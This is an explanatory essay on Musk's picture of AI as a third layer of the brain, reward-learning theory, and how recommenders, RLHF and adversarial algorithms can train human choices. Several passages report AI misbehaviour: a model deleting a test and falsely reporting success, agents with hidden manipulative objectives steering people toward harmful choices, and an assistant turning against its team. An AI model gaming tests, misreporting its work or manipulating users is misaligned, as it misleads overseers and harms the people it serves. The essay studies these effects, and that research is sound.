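# How engagement-optimized AI trains human reward learning, and what that means for proposals to merge with AI

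## The idea of AI as a third layer of the brain, and the learning theory behind it

A merging proposal is a plan for people to join with artificial intelligence, usually through a brain interface, so that they stay in control of it or at least stay relevant. The best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who in 2016 founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants. In his view, the mind already has an old, emotional layer that supplies drives and a newer, cleverer layer that works out how to satisfy them, and AI would be a third. The argument is that if the newer layer serves the older one, an AI far cleverer than either might serve both.

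Whether it would do so depends on what each layer learns from. Most people already use learning machines many times a day. Recommenders, the systems that choose which post or video a user sees next, learn from clicks and viewing time. The companies that run them often optimize them for an engagement metric, a measure of use such as watch time, messages sent or return visits. Users are learning too, and their habits shift with what the system shows them. Anyone who expects human drives to train the machine therefore has to consider that it may also be training those drives.

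### Musk's three layers

Musk set out the analogy at length on Joe Rogan's podcast on September 7, 2018. The first layer is the limbic system, a loose name for structures deep in the brain that take part in emotion, motivation and memory. The second is the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which handles much of perception, language and planning. In The Singju Post's transcript, Musk says that "the cortex is mostly in service to the limbic system" and spends most of its computing power on keeping it happy, although people like to think that the planning part is in charge. In the best case, he said, AI would become a "tertiary cognition layer" in the same kind of symbiosis with the other two. That would require enough information to pass between the cortex and its AI extension that the AI does not, in effect, separate and act on its own.

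Musk described the idea in much the same way in November 2019. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, he called the human brain "a monkey brain with a computer stuck on it." He said one would expect the smart part to control the dumb part, yet "the dumb thing controls the smart thing." In his account, the limbic system doesn't understand what the cortex is doing. It gets hungry, tired or angry, and the cortex works to satisfy it. His favorite example is sex without procreation, which he says people put an enormous amount of thought into only because the limbic system enjoys it.

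In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from August 2024, Musk said that the third layer already partly exists in phones and laptops, and that dating apps devote a great deal of digital computing to the same old drive. When Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk suggested that humans might be a "source of will." In his account, the limbic system supplies a reason to do something, the cortex works on it, and the machine extends that work. He said a benign AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy."

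Fridman objected that human will includes more than limbic impulses, since people also want power and want to relieve suffering. Musk answered that power is "limbic too, I think," and that not everybody wants to relieve suffering, though he acknowledged that people have more cerebral goals, such as understanding the universe. The tone is joking, but the answer matters because if "will" means hunger, lust and status, an AI could serve it perfectly and still neglect a person's considered preferences, meaning the wants that person endorses on reflection.

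Musk doesn't hold strictly to the one-way picture either, since he sometimes describes the cortex controlling limbic instincts. *Limbic–cortex model*, a page on the anonymously written muskwiki, records him in the same 2024 conversation explaining why engineers find it hard to delete parts from a design. They remember the pain of having once deleted something they needed, and have to overcome that memory by "a cortical override to a limbic instinct." In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from the earlier episode 400, he agrees that greater intelligence brings greater control over the instinct for violence.

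### What merging promises

Much of the promise concerns speed. Musk estimates that a person puts out less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many words or symbols in a day. In his view, for an AI that exchanges trillions of bits per second, communicating with a human would be like communicating with a tree. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described Neuralink's long-term aim as raising the rate at which humans can communicate with AI. On October 1, 2026, the Moroccan news site Akhbarona, in *ماسك* (2026), again reported him presenting brain chips as a way to speed up this communication.

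Musk also attaches a political promise to merging with AI. He told the news site Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the existential threat from AI, and Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes him hoping for a "democratization of intelligence," so that governments and large corporations do not monopolize it. He told Rogan that if billions of people took part, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will." Others in the industry share the general hope. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote a 2017 essay called "The Merge." The journalist Ashlee Vance's *The Merge* describes the phrase as Silicon Valley's name for the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

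In 2019, Musk put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with improving AI at "above zero percent." The roboticist Noel Sharkey called the idea "nonsense," according to Brown's *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain*.

The analogy is appealing because it seems to supply a working example of a less intelligent party staying in charge of a more intelligent one. In Musk's account, this has been the case inside every human brain for as long as there have been humans. The usual worry about very capable AI is that the more intelligent party ends up in charge.

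More recently, Musk has compared humans alongside a far more intelligent AI to chimpanzees. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he imagined a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence and called it "foolish" to suppose that people could keep control of it. In July, in an interview with The Economist's editor, partly preserved as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. With a gap in intelligence that large, he said, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge."

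A chimpanzee is less intelligent than a human and controls no humans, but the limbic system is less intelligent than the cortex and supposedly controls it. So a lack of intelligence can't be what decides whether one controls the other. The most likely explanation for the difference is influence over learning. Structures deep in the brain constantly do something close to marking some actions as worth repeating, and a chimpanzee has no way to do that to a human brain.

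### How reward teaches a brain

The theory behind this starts from surprise. A learner carries an expectation of how much reward a situation will bring, compares it with what actually comes, and corrects the expectation by some fraction of the difference. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, two psychologists, published a rule of this kind in 1972 to explain how animals learn which signals predict food or a shock. In its simplest form it has two lines:

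error = reward received − reward expected

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

The error is the reward prediction error. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one experience changes the learner's prediction.

Suppose a woman tries a new video app and expects a reward of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. She loves the first video, which gives her a reward of 1. The error is the reward she got minus the reward she expected, or 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, her expectation rises by half the error, from 0.2 to 0.6. If she loves the next two videos just as much, it rises to 0.8 and then to 0.9. The steps get smaller because the errors do, and once she fully expects the reward, getting it no longer changes her expectation. If the fourth video is worthless, with a reward of 0, the error is −0.9 and her expectation falls to 0.45.

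If the rewards are instead unpredictable, with half the visits bringing a reward of 1 and the rest bringing nothing, her expectation settles close to 0.5 when the learning rate is small. Every visit still produces an error of about 0.5, up or down, however many visits she makes.

Something like this error shows up in the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys while the animals received drops of juice. An unexpected drop set off a burst of firing. After a light or sound had reliably come before the juice for a while, the neurons fired in response to that cue instead and responded little to the juice. When the cue came without the juice, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *Science* in 1997 that these neurons signal a prediction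 error, which is positive when a reward is unexpected, near zero when it is expected, and negative when an expected reward doesn't come.

To explain why the burst moves to the signal, the rule needs one more term. The error has to count any change in what the learner expects as well as the reward that has just arrived:

error = reward now + expectation now − expectation a moment ago

Suppose a chime sounds unexpectedly, and the learner has learned to expect a reward of 0.6 after it. No reward has arrived yet, but the learner's expectation has jumped from 0 to 0.6. The error at the chime is therefore 0.6, and whatever the learner was doing just before gets some of the credit. This is how a cue with no value of its own can come to drive behavior.

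On the standard account, the dopamine burst works as a teaching signal. It strengthens the connections that were active just before it in the striatum, a structure under the cortex that receives signals from most of the cortex and helps select actions. A plan that turned out well becomes easier to select next time, and one that disappointed becomes harder. The dopamine neurons and the striatum are central parts of the reward circuitry, the brain systems that learn what is worth seeking and drive behavior toward it. Musk's "limbic system" is best read as a loose name for this circuitry. Over a lifetime, the cortex accumulates skills that led to outcomes the circuitry registered as rewarding, which is why the cortex would "serve" it. The deeper structures can have this effect without understanding a plan, because they only have to register how it turned out.

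*Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, from Wait But Why, simplifies the brain into three successively dominant layers: the reptilian brain, the limbic system and the neocortex. The cortex and deeper structures constantly influence each other, and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, draws on a long tradition in neuroscience that treats intelligence as a property of the whole brain. Neuroscientists still debate how directly dopamine drives learning in the cortex, because dopamine fibers run far more densely to the striatum than to most of the cortex.

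### The same rule in a machine

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of it in the 1980s, drew on theories of animal learning, which helps explain why it resembles learning in the brain.

The same numbers can describe a recommender that starts with an expectation of 0.2 that a certain user will click on a cooking video. It shows the video, the user clicks, and the program counts the click as a reward of 1. The error is 0.8, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the expectation rises to 0.6, and cooking videos move up that user's list. Large modern systems rarely store a single number per item. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal settings at once, but many of the algorithms still compare the reward obtained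 with the reward expected and reinforce whatever did better than expected.

Brains and machines differ in how their rewards are set, and this difference matters a great deal for the analogy. Evolution and the body determine what counts as a reward in a brain, while a machine's reward is chosen by somebody, usually the operator, the company that runs the system and decides what to optimize it for.

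A learner also follows the reward it gets, even if whoever set the reward intended something else. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Musk as a problem for AI training. A model rewarded for passing a software test, he said, may learn to delete the test and report success. Musk replied that reality is the best verifier, because nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that an AI could obey the laws of physics and still mislead people about what it had done.

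Musk's favorite example, sex, has the same structure. The sexual drive spread because it led to offspring, but people have used the cortex to find many ways to get the pleasure without having children. If this is how the cortex serves the limbic system, it serves a reward signal that can be triggered without the outcome it evolved to promote. A third layer trained on human reactions could likewise trigger reward signals in the first two layers without producing the outcomes those signals once tracked.

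The recommender's rewards come from the woman, so she is its environment. The program is also part of her environment, because it selects which videos she sees and therefore which rewards she gets. In a single evening, the program's estimate of the chance of a click and her expectation of a good time can both rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of them ends up serving the other.

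Musk has tended to assume that the machine will adapt to the brain. When Fridman raised the brain's plasticity in 2019, Musk answered that the brain is "not that plastic" and that the machine would have to do nearly all the adjusting. He was talking about electrodes and decoding nerve signals, and he may well be right about those. But the claim does not apply to reward, because brains revise their expectations of reward quickly and constantly, and anything that supplies rewards can influence those revisions.

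### Liking and wanting

"Making the limbic system happy" also conflates liking, the pleasure taken in an experience, with wanting, the drive to seek it out. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, have spent decades distinguishing the two. Liking and wanting usually occur together, which is why ordinary speech barely separates them.

The evidence comes largely from rodents. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste, much as human infants do, and Berridge and Robinson used such facial reactions to measure liking. They tested rats after a toxin had destroyed almost all of their brain dopamine. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved beside it without artificial feeding, but they still showed the normal signs of pleasure when sugar solution reached their tongues. Later, Berridge and others found that mice with a genetic change that raised their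 dopamine levels went after a sweet reward more eagerly but showed no sign of enjoying it more. In Berridge and Robinson's explanation of addiction, drugs make the wanting system more and more sensitive to cues, while the pleasure stays flat or fades.

They also disagree with part of the standard account of dopamine. They think it mainly makes rewards and cues attractive in the moment, and that its role in learning is secondary. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for the analogy than one might expect, because on either view a system that acts on dopamine can change what a person pursues without making the pursuit any more pleasant.

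A third layer could therefore serve people by bringing them things they enjoy, things they feel driven to seek, or things they would choose after thinking it over. Clicks and return visits record behavior, which follows wanting, the drive to seek something, more closely than it follows enjoyment or considered choice.

Musk has at times described people and AI as influencing each other. In the 2018 conversation with Rogan, he said of Google's search engine that "we're all collectively programming the AI" with questions and answers. He also said that social networks succeed to the extent that they resonate with the limbic system: "The more limbic resonance, the more engagement." In August 2025, when several companion chatbots were on the market, including one from his own company xAI, he wrote on X that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system," using gamers' slang for a knockout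 with a single blow. Futurism reported that he also predicted AI would nevertheless raise the birth rate, adding that "we're gonna program it that way." The "we" here is a company choosing which human drives its product should strengthen, whereas in the original picture of AI as a third layer of the brain, those drives were supposed to direct the AI.

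## What it means for one system to train another

A company that programs a chatbot to strengthen a human drive is doing more than serving that drive. But nearly everything people use changes them a little, so "training" needs a stricter meaning than influence. System A trains system B when three conditions hold:

1. A delivers consequences that depend on what B does.
2. B's lasting dispositions change as a result, so that B later seeks, expects or does different things.
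3. A delivers those consequences, and not others, because of what the change in B does for A's objective.

A dog owner who gives a biscuit each time the dog sits meets all three conditions. The biscuit depends on sitting, the dog becomes more likely to sit next week, and the owner gives the biscuits so that the dog will learn to sit.

The "because" in the third condition doesn't require a plan. Consequences can be selected by evolution, by trial and error, or by a company that keeps whichever design scored best. The condition is met if A would have ended up delivering different consequences had the change in B not helped. On the standard account, the brain's dopamine signals meet the first two conditions, and they meet the third because evolution kept the signals that led to survival and offspring. So in Musk's picture of the brain, the older layer does train the newer one.

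### Influence that falls short of training

Satisfying a preference can leave it unchanged. When a waiter brings a regular customer her usual coffee, she fully expects the reward, so the prediction error is near zero and she learns little from it. A weather app informs her, which changes what she believes and may send her back for an umbrella, but the forecast doesn't depend on what she does.

An argument can change someone permanently, and a persuader may have chosen it for that purpose. But it works by offering reasons, which the listener can examine and reject, and not by rewarding the listener's behavior. Conversation with a chatbot can make this distinction less clear. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent. When the agent had a hidden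 manipulative objective, 62.3% of people shifted toward harmful options in the financial decisions and 42.3% in the emotional ones, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% in the comparison group. The trial measured these shifts after the interaction, so it shows that an agent can steer a decision, but not that anyone's dispositions were different a month later.

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing what the options are worth. The usual example is organ donation, where more people agree to donate if donating is the default. A default works the one time a person sees the form, and the person doesn't have to learn anything. Nudges may also be weaker than their reputation suggests. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, cite a meta-analysis that corrected for journals' tendency to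 publish positive results and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

Something can be habit-forming without training anyone. A sunny park bench rewards whoever sits on it, and a person may end up walking there every day, but nobody arranged the sunshine in response to her habit.

### Hard cases

A slot machine with a fixed payout program can be used to train gamblers even though it never learns anything, because the definition requires only that something selected the payouts for their effect on players. If a manufacturer tries several payout patterns and keeps the ones that bring gamblers back, the company is training the gamblers and the machine is its tool. If the company keeps a design only because every spin favors the house, the machine is habit-forming but isn't a tool for training, because the company didn't choose the design for its effect on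 players' habits.

Some flowers may train bees in the same way, with no company involved. According to *Nicotine in floral nectar pharmacologically influences bumblebee learning of floral features*, caffeine in nectar helps bees remember a flower's scent three times longer than normal, and nicotine makes bumblebees worse at changing their preference once a flower stops being the best choice. No single plant adjusts its nectar in response to a bee, but evolution selects for such nectar if the plants that have it get more faithful pollinators and leave more seed.

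A music teacher who praises clean scales also trains the student, and there is nothing wrong with that. The student came to learn to play, and the teacher praises whatever helps with that, so the teacher's objective includes what the student wants on reflection. The teacher could drift into praising everything, because flattered students keep paying for lessons. That would still be training, but it would teach the student to keep coming back rather than to play.

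A social media feed in date order can produce strong habits because checking it is sometimes rewarding. The feed counts as training its users if the operator compared several orders and kept this one because it made people more eager to return, but not if the operator chose date order because it was simple to build.

A notification badge, the small colored dot on an app's icon, is more trivial, but operators may select it with far more care. In an A/B test, an operator shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one with the better numbers. Tapping the icon clears the badge and usually brings up something new, so the user's behavior has a consequence. Suppose a red badge beats a gray one. If the operator counted taps within the hour, red may have won simply because it is easier to see, which would make the badge closer to a nudge. If the operator counted return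 visits over two months, the test could favor whichever badge builds the stronger checking habit, even if no employee thought about habits. The operator could check for this by removing the badge. If the users who had the red one still open the app more often than those who had the gray one, their dispositions have changed.

### When both sides learn

Many cats wake their owners at six in the morning for food. Karen McComb, who studies animal communication at the University of Sussex, told HealthDay (2009) that cats "have years to train up their owners." In her account, they learn to exaggerate a cry within the purr because doing so gets the owner to respond.

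When a cat cries and its owner gets up to feed it, the cat gets food and learns to cry more, and the owner gets some quiet and learns to get up. Each reinforces the other's behavior, but only the cat benefits from the change it causes, because an owner who wanted to sleep has no use for a cat that cries more. The cat is therefore training the owner, while the owner reinforces the crying without training the cat in the full sense.

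The relationship between cat and owner looks more even in other households. *The Mechanics of Social Interactions Between Cats and Their Owners* (Turner, 2021) reviews observations from 158 homes over three days. In homes where the woman more often accepted the cat's attempts to interact, the cat also more often accepted hers. That would fit mutual training, although three days of observation can't show that either changed the other.

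People and software can change each other too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI on people's judgments about which of two behaviors is better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers tried to make people better trainers by teaching them to judge by the same formula that the learning algorithm assumed they were using. One formula was based on regret, roughly how far a behavior falls short of the best one available. The algorithm learned to perform nearly perfectly more often from people taught this formula than from a control group. Teaching a formula based on total reward worked comparatively poorly.

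Influence often goes both ways, so the direction of training depends on who decides what counts as a reward and whose goal prevails when the two sides want different things. A user's clicks change a recommender, but the operator decided that clicks would count as rewards. If the user wants to go to sleep and the operator wants ten more minutes of viewing, the direction depends on which outcome the system's adjustments favor over time. The direction can be a matter of degree and can differ between users.

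### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a contest that tested how far the timing of rewards alone can shift behavior. Each participant would choose between two options 100 times, and some choices would pay a small reward. Contestants had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, and they tried to draw as many choices as possible to one of them, the target. Some entries fixed the whole schedule in advance. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules are possible, because each option's rewards can fall on any 25 of the 100 trials. Other entries were programs that placed each reward based on the participant's choices so far.

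Dan and Loewenstein tested whether mathematical models of learning could steer choices better than psychological intuition. In simulations, they used Q-learning, a standard model that applies the prediction-error rule to each option and more often picks the one with the higher expected reward. An intuitive schedule, with the target option's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, drew 55% of the simulated learner's choices to the target. A fixed schedule optimized for Q-learning drew 64%, and a program that adapted as it went drew 70%. Steering a learner evidently requires knowing how it learns, since the last two figures fell to 53% and 52% when they optimized for the wrong model of the learner.

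The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants received $0.40 plus one cent per reward, and they didn't know that an algorithm was trying to influence them.

The winner was RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick." Its designers recall in *Behind RaCaS* that colleagues who tried their earlier schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic, so they built an algorithm with a pattern for people to find. At first, every second click on the target was rewarded. From the 12th trial it was every third click, from the 26th every fourth, and from the 41st every fifth, after which the gaps shrank again. Someone who stayed with the target could spot a pattern, see it confirmed, and then discover a slightly longer one. Clicking the other option broke the sequence, which started again only once the person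 had settled back on the target. The pattern itself therefore served as a reward, and disrupting it served as a punishment. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the algorithm went back to an easier pattern.

It still had to place 25 rewards on the other option. It put some of them on trials when the target was also due to give a reward, so a person following the pattern would never see them, and left the rest for the end of the session.

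The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose its target 69.8% of the time on average. The figure was about 64% for the same team's best fixed schedule, which did not differ significantly from the best fixed schedule in the contest.

Strongly biased participants earned less. Under RaCaS, people who put 40% to 60% of their choices on the target collected 28 rewards on average, while everyone else averaged 24.6. This is partly because clicking only one option yields exactly 25 rewards and clicking at random averages 25, so the only way to do better is to switch at the right moments. People attached to the pattern seldom switched, and they missed the rewards that piled up on the other option near the end. The loss was only about three cents, so this is weak evidence about how people would behave with more at stake.

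Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity in itself, and that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete because they leave out the appeal of a pattern. The score alone doesn't establish this. A well-timed schedule also led Dan and Loewenstein's simulated Q-learner to choose the target option 70% of the time, and the Q-learner had no preference for patterns. RaCaS also hid so many of the other option's rewards that clicks on it were rewarded less often, so part of the preference could be ordinary reward learning from misleading experience. The team also acknowledges that it can't separate the appeal of a pattern from a wish for control or a dislike of risk.

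Attempts to predict people's choices provide better evidence. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payoffs drifted. For people left out of the training data, the best classic reward-learning model predicted 60.6% of choices, and a neural network with a richer memory predicted 68.3%. Letting the classic model use any update formula raised its accuracy only to 60.8%, so the formula accounted for little of the gap. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalyzed seven datasets covering 594 people and found that short-term memory combined with a slower, habit-like process explained their learning best. The prediction-error rule is still a useful first approximation, but a system that can also exploit memory,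 habit and the satisfaction of having figured something out has more ways to influence people than the rule suggests.

The contest's organizers drew almost the opposite lesson. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from a mathematical model called CATIE, which beat both Q-learning and intuition. This result most likely applies only to fixed schedules, since RaCaS outscored all of them. CATIE combines average payoffs with trends, inertia and exploration, so it isn't a pure reward learner either.

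### An adversary trained on a model of people

RaCaS began with its designers' hunch about people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead used software to search for weaknesses in how people make choices.

The researchers first built a model of how people choose. It was a recurrent neural network, which has a kind of memory because it carries an internal state from one step to the next. On each trial, the network took in the person's last action, the reward it had brought and what was now on the screen. It then updated its state and gave a probability for each possible next action. In training, the penalty was the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network had given to the action the person took. The penalty was about 0.2 for a probability of 0.8 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The data came from people playing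 without anyone trying to manipulate them.

The researchers then froze this model and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. They used the model as a simulated person because training on real people would have taken far too long. In the reward-choice task, the adversary read the model's internal state, set where the next rewards would fall, and received a reward whenever the model picked the target. When real people played, the model tracked each person's choices, and the adversary used the model's state to determine what that person would get next.

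The reward-choice task had the same rules as the competition. The model was trained on the choices of 484 people, and 157 new people faced the adversary. They chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for simulated players. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target generously at first and then more sparingly. It used up the other option's rewards when the player was about to choose the target. Some simulated players tended to try the other option once and go straight back, so the adversary placed a reward on that option just after they left it.

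An adversary trained against a Q-learner drew 73.4% of that learner's choices but only 58.1% of those made by the model of human choice. The adversary trained for humans drew 55.2% of a Q-learner's choices. The tactics transferred poorly between the two, which is stronger evidence than the RaCaS score that people aren't simple reward learners.

Another task tested self-restraint. In 350 quick trials, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared 10% of the time. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. It spread the rare ones across the session but put more of them toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people in this condition averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order. This isn't training by the definition above, because the adversary received no information about the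 individual player and so couldn't respond to their behavior.

In the last task, which was about trust, a player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the partner chose what share to send back. The adversary played the partner, using a model of 232 people who had played with random repayments. The researchers trained one version to earn as much as it could and another to make the two players' totals equal.

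The profit-seeking version, which played 209 people, made high repayments early to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner making random repayments. The fair version, which played 155 people, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the profit-seeking or random partner did. For example, if a player starts with 20 units and sends 10, the partner receives 30, and returning 10 leaves each with 20. The researchers built both versions with the same method and changed only the objective.

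*Learning to Lie* (2025) describes a similar attack on 25 human teams. Their AI assistant behaved normally for 10 rounds and then worked against them for 15. The drop in the teams' scores was statistically significant when the assistant relied on a model learned from data, but not when it used a hand-built model of human thinking.

### How long the effects last

These experiments show that a system can choose consequences based on how they affect people, and that people's behavior shifts while the consequences continue. None of them tested for lasting change. In the news release from CSIRO (2021), Australia's national science agency, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering."

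The effects may fade. Laboratory tasks with rapid repetition draw on working memory, which holds information only briefly, while people retain better what they learn in spaced sessions (Wimmer and Poldrack, 2021, *Reward learning and working memory*). *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations* followed people's choices over several days and found that two learning processes explained them best: a fast one that forgot by the end of the day, and a slow one whose learning grew stronger by about 5.4% a day. A hundred clicks in one sitting probably engage mostly the fast process.

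But brief training can have lasting effects. In cue-approach training, people see pictures of snacks or faces and respond quickly whenever a cue appears with certain ones, without any outside reward. *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* reports that a month later, in choices between faces they had rated highly, people still picked the trained one 66.8% of the time. About two months after training with snacks, people picked the trained one 56.9% of the time when choosing between the snacks they valued most, but there was no reliable effect for less valued snacks. *Spacing of cue-approach training leads to better maintenance of behavioral change* found that the change in preferences lasted better when the researchers spread the training out. People use phone apps in many short sessions over months or years, which is closer to spaced training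 than to a single laboratory session.

Testing whether a change in preferences lasts takes a long time. For *Mechanisms of Long-Term Nonexternally Reinforced Preference Change*, researchers planned to bring people back 1, 3, 9 and 12 months after cue-approach training. A comparable test of a feed would randomly assign people to use it or go without it, then take it away from everyone and compare what the two groups want a year later.

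## Do human drives already train AI through clicks and ratings?

Anyone can see users change what an app recommends, though it takes a long trial to show that the app has changed them. Someone who finishes three cooking videos soon gets a fourth, and if she loses interest in cooking, the app recommends fewer of them.

In 2018, Musk treated this as an existing partnership. The site organism.earth, which collects talks and quotations, has a fuller version of his remark to Rogan about collectively programming the AI, in which he compares Google's users to "leaves on a big tree" and says that they and Google form "one giant cybernetic collective." He said the same of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. In that conversation he also called the internet a projection of the limbic system, since the things people love, hate and fear are all on it. Together with his point about "limbic resonance," these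 remarks amount to an argument that training already works the way a merging proposal needs it to, with people's drives shaping their behavior, that behavior training the AI, and the AI providing more of what satisfies those drives.

The argument is stronger now than it was in 2018. Older recommenders relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand. In May 2026, X, Musk's social network, wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its "For You" feed. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, now uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict what that user will do with each new post. The network started with no built-in preferences and learned nearly everything it has learned about people's interests from their behavior.

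### From a drive to a model update

Suppose a man scrolling through X sees a stranger's insulting post about his home town, gets angry and types a reply. The anger is his own, although X's software selected the post. He also chose to reply, but only from the actions that X's designers had put on the screen. Those included tapping a heart and marking the post "not interested," but not recording that it had spoiled his evening.

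X's servers then log an event. Engineers decide which events to keep and in how much detail, for example whether to count the seconds he spent looking at the post. The log contains his reply but doesn't record that he was angry. People at the company also decide how much a reply counts compared with a like or a block. Finally, training adjusts the network so that it would have given his reply a higher probability.

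His behavior does determine which way the network's settings move, but the company chose what the network should predict and decides how to use the predictions.

### What a reply is worth on X

X's code makes this division of labor unusually easy to see. For each post that a user might be shown, the network predicts the probability of various actions, and the feed ranks posts by a weighted sum:

score = sum, over all the actions, of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

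The probabilities come from what people have done. The weights come from X.

The company published its weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. It left them out of a later release "for security reasons," according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. On August 13, 2026, it published working weights again, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported, and it has changed them several times since. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, goes through each release with the help of the AI model Claude and gives these values from one that came out after November 24:

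| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Send the post to a friend by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Suppose two of a user's mutual follows (people who follow the user and whom the user follows back) have each written a post. The network predicts a 30% chance that the user will like the first post and a 0.2% chance of a reply. For the second, more provocative post, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. Each post has a 0.2% chance of being marked "not interested." Counting only these actions, the first post scores 0.212 + 0.04 − 0.111, or about 0.14, and the second scores 0.035 + 0.6 − 0.111, or about 0.52. The second post ranks far higher,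 although the user is only one-sixth as likely to like it.

Each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, so the −234 doesn't mean that one report cancels 330 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, corrects the same misunderstanding about the earlier figures. Reports are so rare that even a worrying chance of one is a tiny number, and it needs a large weight to affect the ranking. In that version, X also adjusted the scores after adding them up. For example, it cut the score of a stranger's post by a quarter and lowered the score of each further post by the same author.

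The weights can change even when what users want doesn't. In July 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that the feed would favor mutual follows. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes Bier explaining that the data had been missing and that replies had come to feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize." In the August code, a likely reply to a mutual follow's original post had a weight of 20, while other replies had a weight of 5. X decided to count these replies four times as much, without any matching rise in people's urge to answer their friends.

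It is also hard to tell from a single weight whom a change favors. Measured in likes, X's penalty for a likely "not interested" fell from about 86 in August to about 79, because the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 while the penalty grew from 43.2 to 55.72. The growth in the penalty alone would suggest that X is paying more attention to complaints.

Other operators publish less. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says that the feed's models and their input signals "change frequently as the system learns and improves over time."

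### Training on human ratings

Chatbots learn from judgments as well as from behavior. In the usual form of RLHF, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score. A formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

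probability that the rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts about a 73% chance that the rater prefers A. If the rater picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Once the reward model predicts raters' choices well enough, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

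Ratings seem a better guide than clicks to what people want on reflection, since raters have time to think. But the developer chooses the raters and tells them what "better" means. Before 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, selecting them partly by how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. It told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If the same contractors had followed the second set of instructions from the start, they would have trained a somewhat different model.

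Developers can also shape the raters, as when researchers in the RLHF experiment taught people to judge by the formula their algorithm assumed. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings from users instead of contractors, but the developer still chooses whether to train on those ratings and how much weight to give them.

### When behavior misreports what a person wants

Even an operator that wanted only to serve its users would have to work out what they want from what they do, and people do many things they don't endorse. Shirali (2025) points out in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* that recommenders and chatbots trained on ratings usually depend on the assumption that people's preferences are consistent. If they are, more engagement or approval means the person is better off.

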